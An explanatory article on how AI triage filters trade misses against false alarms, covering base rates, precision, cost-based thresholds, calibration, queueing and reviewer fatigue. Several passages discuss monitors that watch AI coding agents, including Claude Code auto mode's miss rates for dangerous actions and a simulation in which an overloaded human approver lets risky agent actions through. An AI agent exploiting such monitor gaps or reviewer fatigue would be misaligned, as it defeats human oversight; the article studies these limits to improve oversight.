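# Misses and false alarms when AI filters decide what people see

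## What a triage filter does and the two errors it can make

A triage filter scores incoming items and decides which ones a person sees, in what order or in what shortened form. An email assistant that receives 200 messages in a day and shows its user ten of them is a triage filter. Suppose nine of the 200 needed an answer and eight of those nine are among the ten. The user loses a few seconds on each of the other two, a newsletter and a receipt. She never sees the ninth message that needed an answer, in which her landlord asks her to confirm the lease by Friday.

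The newsletter and the receipt are false alarms, because the filter flagged them (put them before a person) when they did not need attention. The landlord's message is a miss, because it needed attention and the filter did not flag it. Statisticians call false alarms false positives and misses false negatives. The two errors seldom do equal harm, and they may affect different people. Here the false alarms take a little of the user's time, while the miss could make her lose the flat and leaves the landlord waiting for a reply.

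Some people already use AI to triage their email. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler describes three AI agents that send him a morning summary of the overnight news and the key messages in his inbox. He has also set up a running checklist of the emails he must answer. He predicts that "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me" will soon be a common new excuse.

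### The common design

In most triage filters, a model scores each incoming item on how likely it is to need attention. A human reviewer then sees the items that score above a threshold.

A filter can have a threshold even if nobody set one as a number. An assistant that always shows ten emails has a quota, which acts as a threshold that changes from day to day. However good the model is, that quota guarantees at least five misses on a day with 15 urgent emails and at least seven false alarms on a day with three. Many filters that use language models give only a yes or no instead of a score, so the wording of the instruction acts as the threshold. For example, an instruction to flag anything doubtful sets a low threshold.

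Email is the most familiar case. On 8 January 2026, Google announced AI Inbox, a view of Gmail that shows suggested to-dos and topic summaries (Android Authority, 2026). By October it was reaching paying users, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out AI Inbox and Gmail Live to paid users* (2026). Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* lists the signals behind its choices, including whom the user emails often, who is in the contacts list and what relationships the model can infer from the text of messages. Some messages are never scored, because the feature draws only on Gmail's Primary tab and does not support attachments or encrypted email, according to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*. If a bill's due date appears only in an attached PDF, or if Gmail has sorted a school notice into the Promotions tab, AI Inbox will miss it whatever the threshold.

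In a company's security team, the items are alerts from network-monitoring software, and the reviewers are analysts. A language model closes the alerts that look harmless and passes the rest to the analysts, often with a short summary of the evidence.

A news digest also filters the night's stories, but its output is a few sentences, and its length sets the threshold for what gets in. In any summary, a miss is an omission. The digest can leave out a whole story, or mention it but leave out the one fact that mattered. For example, a summary of an airline's email might include the new seat number but not the new departure time.

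A newer use of filters is to monitor AI agents, since an agent that writes software or works alone for hours takes far more actions than anyone will read. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who lets the agent continue if the alarm was false. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a filter called auto mode that checks individual actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) said that auto mode would replace routine approval prompts for new sessions on most subscriptions on August 14. A miss lets a harmful action go ahead, while a false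 alarm often takes no human time because the agent tries again.

### A worked example

If 100 of 10,000 items need attention, the base rate, the share of all items that need attention, is 1%. A filter that flags 90 of those 100 items and misses ten has a sensitivity of 90%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of items needing attention that the filter flags. If the filter also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless items, its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 5%.

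The reviewer therefore receives 585 flagged items, and 90 of them need attention. The filter catches nine problems in ten, but its precision, the share of flagged items that need attention, is about 15%.

The other 9,415 items go unseen. Ten of them needed attention, so the false omission rate, the share of unflagged items that needed attention, is about 0.1%. The rate is this low mostly because few items needed attention in the first place. Even a filter that flagged nothing would have a false omission rate of only 1%. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AIDA, a language-model system for security alerts, on 1,247 alerts. Of the alerts AIDA dismissed, 99.3% were benign, so its false omission rate was 0.7%. A company under attack would instead want to know the share of all attacks that AIDA missed, which was 3.1%, or seven attacks.

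Now let the base rate fall to 0.1% and leave the filter as it is. Ten items need attention, and the filter flags nine of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless items, about 500. Precision drops to less than 2%. The reviewer's pile has hardly shrunk, from 585 flags to about 509, but one flag in 57 is now worth having, where before it was roughly one in six or seven. With a base rate *b*, a sensitivity *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the general rule is:

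precision = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When problems are rare, there are so many harmless items that even a small false-alarm rate *f* can produce more false alarms than correct flags. To get back to 15% precision at the lower base rate, the filter would need to cut its false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.5%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same rule to detectors of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, one detector has a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of detectors has a precision of only 13% because its false-alarm rate is more than nine times as high.

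People are bad at this arithmetic. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats the standard example of breast cancer screening with 80% sensitivity, a 10% false-alarm rate and a base rate of 1%. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people judge a positive result by the quality of the test and forget how rare the condition is. A reviewer who hears that a filter is "90% sensitive" may well expect nine in ten flags to be correct.

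Reviewers also may not have time to examine all 585 flags. Review capacity is the number of flags that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. If it is 200, the other 385 flags get a glance or nothing, and some of the 90 correct flags will be among them. Alarm fatigue can make this worse. After many alarms that needed no action, people respond to new ones more slowly, more weakly or not at all. In either case, the filter's sensitivity overstates the share of problems that people deal with.

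### Moving the threshold and improving the model

Errors happen because some harmless items look alarming and some important ones look dull, so the scores of the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold selects more items from both groups, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Raising it does the reverse. The table shows this trade-off for the 10,000 items at the 1% base rate, using the standard assumption that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The last row is for a hypothetical better model that separates the two curves further.

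| Setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Lower threshold | 97 | 3 | about 1,465 | 6% |
| Higher threshold | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
| Better model | 93 | 7 | 198 | 32% |

Real inboxes behave in much the same way. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) tested several filters on 231 emails from one inbox, 68 of which needed a reply or a task. A simple statistical classifier wrongly ignored 12 of the 68 and left 4 noise emails in the inbox. With a threshold that gave more weight to misses, it ignored 7 and left 33, or about six extra noise emails for every miss avoided. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms the inbox's owner considers as bad as one miss. The new threshold is better if the number is ten, but not if it is three. Decision theory has a formula that turns this number into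 the best threshold.

Switching to a stronger model reduced both errors in deciding what to hide, which no change of threshold could do. The weakest language model in the action test, Tev1 0.8B, ignored 25 of the 68 emails and left 40 noise emails. A stronger one, Nimble v4-max, ignored 8 and left 19, though it also created 28 useless tasks, compared with the weaker model's 11.

Lowering a filter's threshold can greatly increase the amount people have to read. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) studied a language model that sorted software bug reports by severity. The model labelled only 36% of the critical reports as critical, but it put most of the others one level down. A team that reviewed everything in the top levels would therefore catch 95% of the critical reports, but it would have to read 57% of all reports in the test set. With the mix of severities in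 the wider pool, it would have to read about 74%, so the filter would save it about a quarter of its reading.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the choices that one filter offers. It plots the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. The name comes from radar engineers, who developed the curve during the Second World War. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing, and climbs to the top right, where it flags everything. Random scores would give a straight diagonal line. A useful filter's curve rises above that line towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is full and there are no false alarms. Changing the threshold moves the filter to a different point on the same curve, and a better model has a higher curve. The area under the curve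 is the chance that a randomly chosen item needing attention scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for a two-stage filter. The first stage is a quick check instructed to lean towards blocking. On its own, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first stage flags. With both stages, the filter blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

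The curve doesn't show the base rate. The filter in the worked example sits at the same point, with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% of real cases caught, whether its precision is 15% or 2%. Even an excellent curve therefore gives little indication of how much of a reviewer's time will go to false alarms.

### Which errors a reviewer can see

Reviewers see every false alarm because the filter sends it to them. People discover a miss only if it causes noticeable harm or someone checks the discarded items.

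In the worked example, the reviewer can calculate the filter's precision from her queue, but not its sensitivity, because the queue doesn't include the items the filter missed. If the filter had missed 100 good items instead of ten, its sensitivity would have been 47% rather than 90%, but her queue would still have contained the same 585 flagged items, 90 of them good.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that decided which security alerts should reach an analyst. The model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3, but it also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. Of the 39 attack cases that earlier stages had detected, 12 to 17 disappeared from the queue entirely, and the analyst would have seen no sign of them.

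Errors can go unnoticed even when people see the output every day. Lucca studied an email agent, already in daily use, that sorted messages into types such as request or newsletter. On his sample, its labels were right 28% of the time, while giving every message the most common type would have been right 57% of the time. The failure was "invisible until someone counted" because the agent had written the labels itself, so its records contained nothing to contradict them.

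Trust in a filter can grow from the same one-sided evidence. Siegler at first kept checking his inbox himself, but after a few months he was content to leave it to the agents because he found them very good at picking out what matters. His own checks were his only routine way to find a miss, so without them he depends on the sender writing again.

Feedback buttons have the same limit. Google explains that AI Inbox users can remove a suggested to-do or rate it down. These controls appear beside displayed items, so users can report false alarms but not emails that the filter missed.

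## Theory: where to set the threshold when the reviewer is reliable

The best threshold for a triage filter depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that an email needs attention, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If the filter flags the email, the flag is a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost (the average over many such emails) is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. If the filter hides the email, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. Flagging is cheaper when

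*p* × C_M > (1 − *p*) × C_FA

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of C_M to C_FA. Suppose the woman with the landlord considers one missed email as bad as 50 useless ones. Her threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. If she considers it as bad as only five, her threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. An email with a 10% chance of mattering should therefore reach her at 50:1 but not at 5:1.

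The table applies the rule to the earlier worked example of 10,000 items, with the same bell-curve assumption.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 46 | 54 | 12 |
| 5:1 | 17% | 67 | 33 | 64 |
| 50:1 | 2% | 89 | 11 | 444 |
| 500:1 | 0.2% | 98 | 2 | about 1,800 |

### Where the rule comes from

The computer scientist Charles Elkan set out the rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). He points out that it can be right to act as if something is true even when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

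In Elkan's version, each cost is the difference in outcome between two ways of treating the same item. A correct flag also takes time to read, so C_M is the harm of the miss minus that reading time. The costs can also vary from item to item. Elkan supposes that a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because it annoys the customer. Approving an honest payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. By the same logic, an email filter should need less evidence to flag a message that might be about a lease than one that might be about a lunch.

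Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how observers detect faint signals in noise, leads to the same rule. It measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more common a score is among items that matter than among harmless ones. The filter should flag an item when this number exceeds the odds against an item mattering, divided by the cost ratio. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 99 to 1, so with a 50:1 cost ratio the score must be about twice as common among items that matter. At a base rate of 0.1%, it must be about 20 times as common. The threshold on *p* is 2% in both cases, because *p* already takes the base rate into account.

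### Reading a cost ratio back from a threshold

The rule also works in reverse. Flagging everything above a probability *T* is best when a miss is (1 − *T*)/*T* times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 10% therefore implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 50% implies that the two are equally bad.

Many filters start with a threshold of 50% because that is their software's default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that the 50% default is most likely not the best choice. In the table, it misses more than half of the items that matter. A team that keeps the default is deciding how to weigh misses against false alarms, even if nobody on the team has discussed it.

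If a filter doesn't give probabilities, its owner can check what share of the items just above the threshold mattered. Precision overstates this share because it also includes the obvious cases. The original filter in the worked example had a precision of 15%, but an item right at its threshold had only a 1.7% chance of mattering. Its threshold therefore implied that a miss was about 58 times as bad as a false alarm. The higher threshold implied about 8 times, and the lower one about 340 times.

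Choosing between two versions of a filter also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At the error rates given earlier, the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode then prevents about 81,000 wrongful blocks per million actions but lets through 104 more dangerous actions. Anyone who prefers the two-stage version on these grounds must think that one missed dangerous action is no worse than about 780 wrongful blocks. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the figure is about 7,800. It is therefore hard to infer the value judgement behind a setting without knowing the base rate.

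### Comparing filters across a range of cost ratios

People who can't agree on one cost ratio may still agree on a range. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, developed a way to compare medical prediction models across such a range. For each threshold *T*, they calculate the model's net benefit. With the base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* that the model has at that threshold:

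net benefit = *b* × *s* − (1 − *b*) × *f* × *T*/(1 − *T*)

The formula subtracts the false alarms, weighted according to the cost ratio, from the correct flags. At a ratio of 9:1, nine false alarms cancel one correct flag. A decision curve plots net benefit against *T*, alongside the net benefit of flagging everything and of flagging nothing.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer that needs early treatment. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An extra test has a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so among 100 men it finds four of the ten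 cancers and leads to nine unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of 4 − 9/9 = 3 cancers. Biopsying all 100 men finds all ten cancers but causes 90 unnecessary biopsies, so its net benefit is 10 − 90/9 = 0. For a doctor with a threshold of 2%, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of about 8 and the test less than 4. A prediction model in the same study beats every alternative except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where it is again better to biopsy everyone.

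The method should work equally well for email or security alerts, since it needs only the base rate and the two error rates. It can also show how much harm a wrong cost ratio does. The 50:1 setting in the table catches 89 items and raises 444 false alarms. For someone who thinks a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the false alarms roughly cancel the benefit of the correct flags, so the filter is worth about as much as one that flags nothing.

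Researchers have to set the reasonable range of thresholds from the harms of the two errors before they look at a decision curve. Vickers and colleagues say a frequent misunderstanding is to use the curve to choose the threshold, where researchers find the range in which their model does well and then tell patients to use a threshold in that range. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends decision curves and advises researchers to plot only the reasonable range. For a screening tool for opioid misuse, *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* used thresholds from 5% to 50%, which covers a wide range of opinion, from a missed patient being 19 times as bad as a false alarm to the two being equally bad. According to the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, few studies of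 machine-learning models in heart surgery include a decision curve, so for most published models there is no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

### Capping one error

Another approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is to set a maximum for one error and then make the other as small as possible. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they asked whether it is more serious to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. They thought the answer depended on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

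People tend to prefer a cap when they can't put a number on the costs or already have a limit to meet. "Miss no more than 5% of real attacks" is easier to discuss, and to write into a contract, than "a miss is 170 times as bad as a false alarm". *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) makes this argument and adds that costs are especially hard to choose when there are more than two categories. A cap also requires less of the model, which only has to rank items correctly.

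A filter can exceed an error cap on new data even if it met the cap on the data used to set its threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each. For each dataset, they chose the threshold that just kept the error within 5% on that data. About half of the resulting filters exceeded 5% on new data, because a sample is about as likely to understate an error rate as to overstate it.

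Their solution is to set the threshold more cautiously, using items that were not used in training. By their formula, a company that wants 95% confidence that its filter misses no more than 5% of attacks needs at least 59 known attacks for this step. With exactly 59, it must set the threshold at the lowest score among them. Few organisations have many confirmed examples of the attacks they most fear. The 52 real dangerous actions in the test of auto mode would be too few for this guarantee, even if the filter had caught all of them.

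A cap doesn't avoid the value judgement either. In the worked example, a filter that misses 5% of the items that matter raises 990 false alarms, and its setting implies a cost ratio of about 170:1. If problems become ten times rarer, the same cap implies a ratio of about 1,700:1, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad a miss is. The reviewer gets about as many false alarms as before, but only a tenth of the catches. A fixed cost ratio would have raised the threshold instead. Caps are therefore a poor choice where the base rate varies a lot, unless someone revises them.

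### Why the scores must be real probabilities

The cost rule compares a model's score with a probability, so it works only if the model is calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 2% of the items scored 2% turn out to matter, about 30% of those scored 30%, and so on. A model can rank items well without being calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The ranking and the area under the ROC curve stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer is told his risk is 4% and decides against a biopsy. They also cite a real prostate model that did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

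Suppose an email filter understates tenfold the probability that each email matters. Its owner thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and sets the threshold at 2%. The filter then hides every email with less than a 20% chance of mattering, which would be the right policy if a miss were only 4 times as bad.

Calibration often fails because problems were more or less common in the training data than in actual use. Developers who have few examples of problems sometimes train on a mix in which half the items are problems. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the resulting scores. If only 1% of items in actual use are problems, a score of 90% from such a model means a probability of about 8%, and a 2% threshold corresponds to a score of about 66%. Flagging every item with an uncorrected score above 2% would therefore flag far too much.

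When the scores are wrong in a less predictable way, the owner can label a sample of items and find the right threshold by testing different ones on it. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes, an older method often used in spam filters, which usually ranks items correctly but tends to give probabilities that are too extreme. Low thresholds require a lot of labelling, because only one in 50 of the items near a 2% threshold matters.

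### Building the cost ratio into training

Developers can also build how much worse a miss is than a false alarm into the model itself. During training, a model makes predictions on labelled examples and receives a penalty for each error. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, developers can make the penalty for a miss 99 times as large. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that this can produce a worse model, even when the model is judged by the weighted penalty.

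They compared two methods. In weighted training, errors on one chosen category counted 99 times as much as errors on the others. In the other method, they trained the model with equal weights and then applied the 99:1 ratio to its probabilities. They tried both methods on about 91,000 chest X-rays, using a neural network that sorted the images by disease, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. For each category, they trained the model five times with each method.

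The table shows how much better the models did on average when the researchers applied the ratio afterwards. The weighted penalty measures the quality of the probabilities. The decision score measures how often the final choice was right, with the chosen category counting 99 times as much.

| Category with extra weight | Reduction in weighted penalty | Gain in decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
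| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cat photographs | 27% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree photographs | 15% | 0.9% |

The paper explains the result by separating two things a model learns in training: how to tell cases apart, and which answer to give when it is unsure. The 99:1 weighting gives the right incentive for choosing an answer but weakens the incentive to tell cases apart. If one X-ray has a 10% chance of showing pneumonia and another has a 50% chance, the answers that minimise the penalty under this weighting are about 92% and 99%. A model that gives both images nearly the same high answer incurs little extra penalty. Because training adjusts the model to reduce its penalty, there is little pressure to learn the difference between them. With equal weights, the best answers are 10% and 50%, so the model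 gains much more by learning to distinguish the images.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers for triage filters. A filter usually chooses only whether to flag something, while the models in this study chose among many categories. Earlier work by three of the authors treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found a small effect in the same direction. The gains in actual decisions were also modest, and zero for two of the four diseases. Even the pneumonia result depends on few cases, since only about 0.3% of the training images showed the disease. If the test images had the same mix, about 50 of them did. The theory also allows for the opposite result, since weighting could help where the easy part of learning is very easy.

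The study also doesn't support ignoring costs. For pneumonia, weighted training clearly beat a model with equal weights and unadjusted probabilities. The safest reading is that developers should train the model to give good probabilities and apply the cost ratio at the threshold. Elkan gave the same advice in 2001, though he expected weighting to make little difference rather than to do harm. This approach also lets an owner who revises the cost ratio move the threshold without retraining the model.

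### The reviewer in the formula

The cost rule also assumes that the reviewer judges every flag equally well. In the formula, a flag prevents the loss C_M, which is true only if the reviewer recognises the important item. Muric and Minton (2026) state this assumption openly in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. Their system decides the clear cases by itself and sends the uncertain ones to a person. They treat this person as perfect and assign every review the same cost.

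The rule still works if the reviewer makes mistakes at a steady rate. If she recognises only half of the important items she sees, a flag prevents half as much harm on average. A 50:1 ratio then works like 25:1, and the best threshold rises from about 2% to about 4%. But the formula treats each item separately, so using it means assuming she is as careful with the 500th flag of the day as with the fifth, however many of the others were false alarms.

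## Theory: how limited and tiring attention changes the best threshold

The harm a flag does depends partly on what it interrupts. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz and his colleagues Jacobs and Hovel studied when a computer should interrupt its user to announce an email. They compared the expected harm of interrupting her, which depends on what she is doing, with the expected harm of staying silent, which builds up until she would have looked at her inbox anyway. The computer should alert her when the delay would do more harm than the interruption.

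Suppose an email has a 10% chance of being urgent, and an urgent email costs the user $30 for every hour it goes unread. The expected cost of delay is then $3 an hour. If she would next check her inbox in two hours, an alert now saves her $6 on average. The computer estimates a 50% chance that she is writing a report, when an interruption would cost her $8, and a 50% chance that she is browsing, when it would cost $1. The expected cost of interrupting her is $4.50, so the computer should alert her. If she would check her inbox in one hour, the alert would save only $3, and the computer should not send it.

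The threshold for an alert is therefore a 7.5% chance of urgency in the first case and 15% in the second. If the computer detected that she was browsing, the two-hour threshold would fall below 2%. People who rarely check their inboxes need a low threshold, because only an alert will limit the delay. That includes anyone who, like Siegler, has left the checking to AI agents.

Several messages can share one interruption. If an interruption costs $4.50, two emails that would each save $3 don't justify separate alerts, but a single alert for both would save $6. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the savings can overstate an alert's value when the messages are about the same thing.

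They also trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails to estimate urgency from signs such as the sender, future dates and phrases like "as soon as possible". On 200 emails, its estimates correlated at 0.9 with scores one author had given by hand. They were still developing ways to assess interruption costs.

### When reviewers run out of time

The basic cost rule lets a filter flag any number of items. A team that can review only 200 a day should instead rank the items and review the top 200.

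In the worked example with 10,000 items, the original threshold produced 585 flags, 90 of them correct. If the team reviews the first 200 flags to arrive, it will reach about 31 of the correct ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it will reach about 75 by reviewing the 200 items with the highest scores instead.

Suppose a team counts reading a useless flag as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 50. It would like to review every item with more than a 2% chance of mattering, but it only has time for the top 200, and the last of these has about a 9% chance. Each false alarm in the top 200 therefore wastes reading time and displaces an item that might have mattered. Reviewing that item would have been worth about 3.5, so the false alarm causes a total loss of about 4.5.

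The cutoff also rises with the workload. If twice as many items arrive at the same base rate, the last item in the top 200 has about a 25% chance of mattering. The share of important items that the team sees falls from 75% to about 61%, even though the filter is as good as before.

When items differ in seriousness or in how long they take to check, the team should rank them by the harm it can expect to prevent per minute. A security alert that takes two minutes to check and has a 10% chance of being a real attack should come before an equally serious one that takes ten minutes and has a 20% chance.

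### What waiting adds to the cost

Flags arrive unevenly, so some of them wait even when the team has enough time overall. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory to study people who check AI output. For a single queue with random arrivals, the standard formula is:

average wait = *u*/(1 − *u*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × average review time

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Suppose a review takes five minutes on average and *v* is 1. A flag then waits an average of 20 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 95 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. About 19% more flags make the wait nearly five times as long, for correct flags as well as false alarms.

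Because each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, a minute of the reviewer's time has a price, which rises as the queue gets busier. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers see an AI draft, estimate the chance that it contains an error and check it only if

chance of error > price of reviewer time / (*k* × *K*)

where *K* is the loss if an error escapes and *k* is how quickly checking removes errors. The same rule could set a filter's threshold.

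In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts stays the same. Risky drafts take longer to check and cause more repair work, so reviewers' time becomes more valuable. The cutoff for checking a draft rises from about 11% to 33%, even though reviewers are busy only 62% of the time, up from 50%. They also spend less time on each draft they check. Under the formula, the checking time for a draft with a 50% chance of error falls by almost three-quarters.

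In the model, raising the cutoff this way is the best response to the queue, even though it looks careless. The numbers are illustrative, and a team whose backlog does little harm has no reason to do the same.

In radiology, AI often decides only the order in which radiologists review scans. Cai and Zychlinski's *When AI Is Not Enough* models a department in which the AI sorts scans into "suspected positive" and "suspected negative" queues, and radiologists review both. If the AI misses a sick patient, that patient may wait in the slower queue.

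Such systems usually put suspected positives first. Cai and Zychlinski instead calculate an index for each queue and give priority to the queue with the higher index. The index is the harm from waiting that radiologists can prevent by working on that queue, plus the value of correcting the AI's errors there. It depends on how fast radiologists review cases, how harmful waiting is, how many patients give up and leave, the AI's miss and false-alarm rates, and how common the disease is.

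In one example, correcting a missed disease is worth 15 times as much as correcting a false alarm. Under the formula, with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, the suspected negatives come first once about 59% of patients have the disease. If only 15% have it, the suspected negatives come first only when sensitivity is below about 26%. In both cases, the priority switches when about 13% or 14% of the suspected negatives are sick, so this share, called the false omission rate, is the figure to check when deciding which queue should go first.

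The model can also include limits on average waiting times, but an average can hide long waits for the patients the AI missed. Suppose suspected positives wait one hour and suspected negatives wait 24. At 90% sensitivity, the average sick patient waits 3.3 hours. That is well within the 12 hours that NHS England recommends for urgent reports, yet one sick patient in ten waits 24 hours.

Cai and Zychlinski also account for radiologists taking longer over scans that the AI got wrong, because they have to overturn its first reading. When such scans took 2.2 times as long as correctly sorted ones, the drawbacks could outweigh the benefits, and Cai and Zychlinski suggest that a department might do better without the AI. This conclusion is weaker than their others because the model counts every corrected AI error as a gain, so a more accurate AI can get a lower score. The model is better suited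 to dividing radiologists between the queues than to deciding whether to use AI.

### When reviewers tire

The models so far leave out fatigue. If more flags make people less careful, a more sensitive filter can lead to fewer catches.

In a hypothetical example, filter A flags 80% of the real cases, and its reviewers recognise 90% of those. Filter B flags 95%, but its overloaded reviewers recognise only 55% of those. People therefore catch 72% of the real cases with filter A (0.80 × 0.90) and about 52% with filter B (0.95 × 0.55). To match filter A, filter B's reviewers would have to recognise about 76% of the real cases they see.

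Suppose a queue contains 90 real cases, of which reviewers recognise 90%, and every 100 extra flags lower that share by one percentage point. Each extra flag then makes them miss an average of 0.009 more real cases elsewhere in the queue, so it must have at least a 1% chance of being a real case just to make up for that. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold rises from about 2.2% to 3.2%, an increase of almost half, even though the decline in recognition is too slow for anyone to notice during a day.

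Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies this idea to a filter that decides which actions of an AI coding agent need a person's approval. He wrote and labelled 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. He then assigned these costs:

| Type of action | Cost if the filter allows it | Cost if the filter flags it |
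|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs and a reviewer who never makes a mistake, the best policy was to flag almost everything. The filter, a language model combined with some fixed rules, could not reliably tell dangerous actions from safe ones, so it had to flag nearly all the safe ones to catch every dangerous one.

It is also unclear which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the base rate of risky actions is 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and 64% by the cautious one's. Human reviewers might agree more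 or less than these simulated ones.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action the filter flags until she reaches her capacity. Each flag after that lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she reaches that minimum at about the 65th flag. The table shows the share of actions that the filter should flag to let the fewest dangerous ones through, whether the filter allows them or the tired reviewer approves them.

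| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to flag | Dangerous actions let through | Let through if the filter flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flags | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 flags | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 flags | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, flagging everything was worse than flagging about two-thirds of the actions. Turan says this result follows from the fatigue curve, which he assumed and did not measure on people. The simulation shows that more flags can make a system less safe if reviewers tire in this way, but it did not test whether real reviewers do.

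The percentages would also differ in practice, because two-thirds of the actions here (83 of 125) count as dangerous. By Turan's formula, even if the filter flagged exactly those 83, more than a third of them would get through at a capacity of 25. Most of the failures at the best setting therefore occur because there are too many dangerous actions for one person to review, which is not the usual problem when danger is rare.

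Extra flags would do little harm if the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, because she would reach those before the less risky flags tired her. A security team can sort its alerts this way. Someone approving an agent's actions often has to review them in the order they arrive, because the agent waits for an answer before taking its next step.

### Learning to defer

In a research field called learning to defer, researchers train AI systems to choose which cases to decide themselves and which to pass to a person. An older approach passes on every case where the model has low confidence, but learning to defer also estimates whether the person would do better. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about a case and the person only 55%, the model should keep it despite its low confidence. A triage filter makes the same kind of choice, because hiding an item amounts to deciding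 that it needs no attention.

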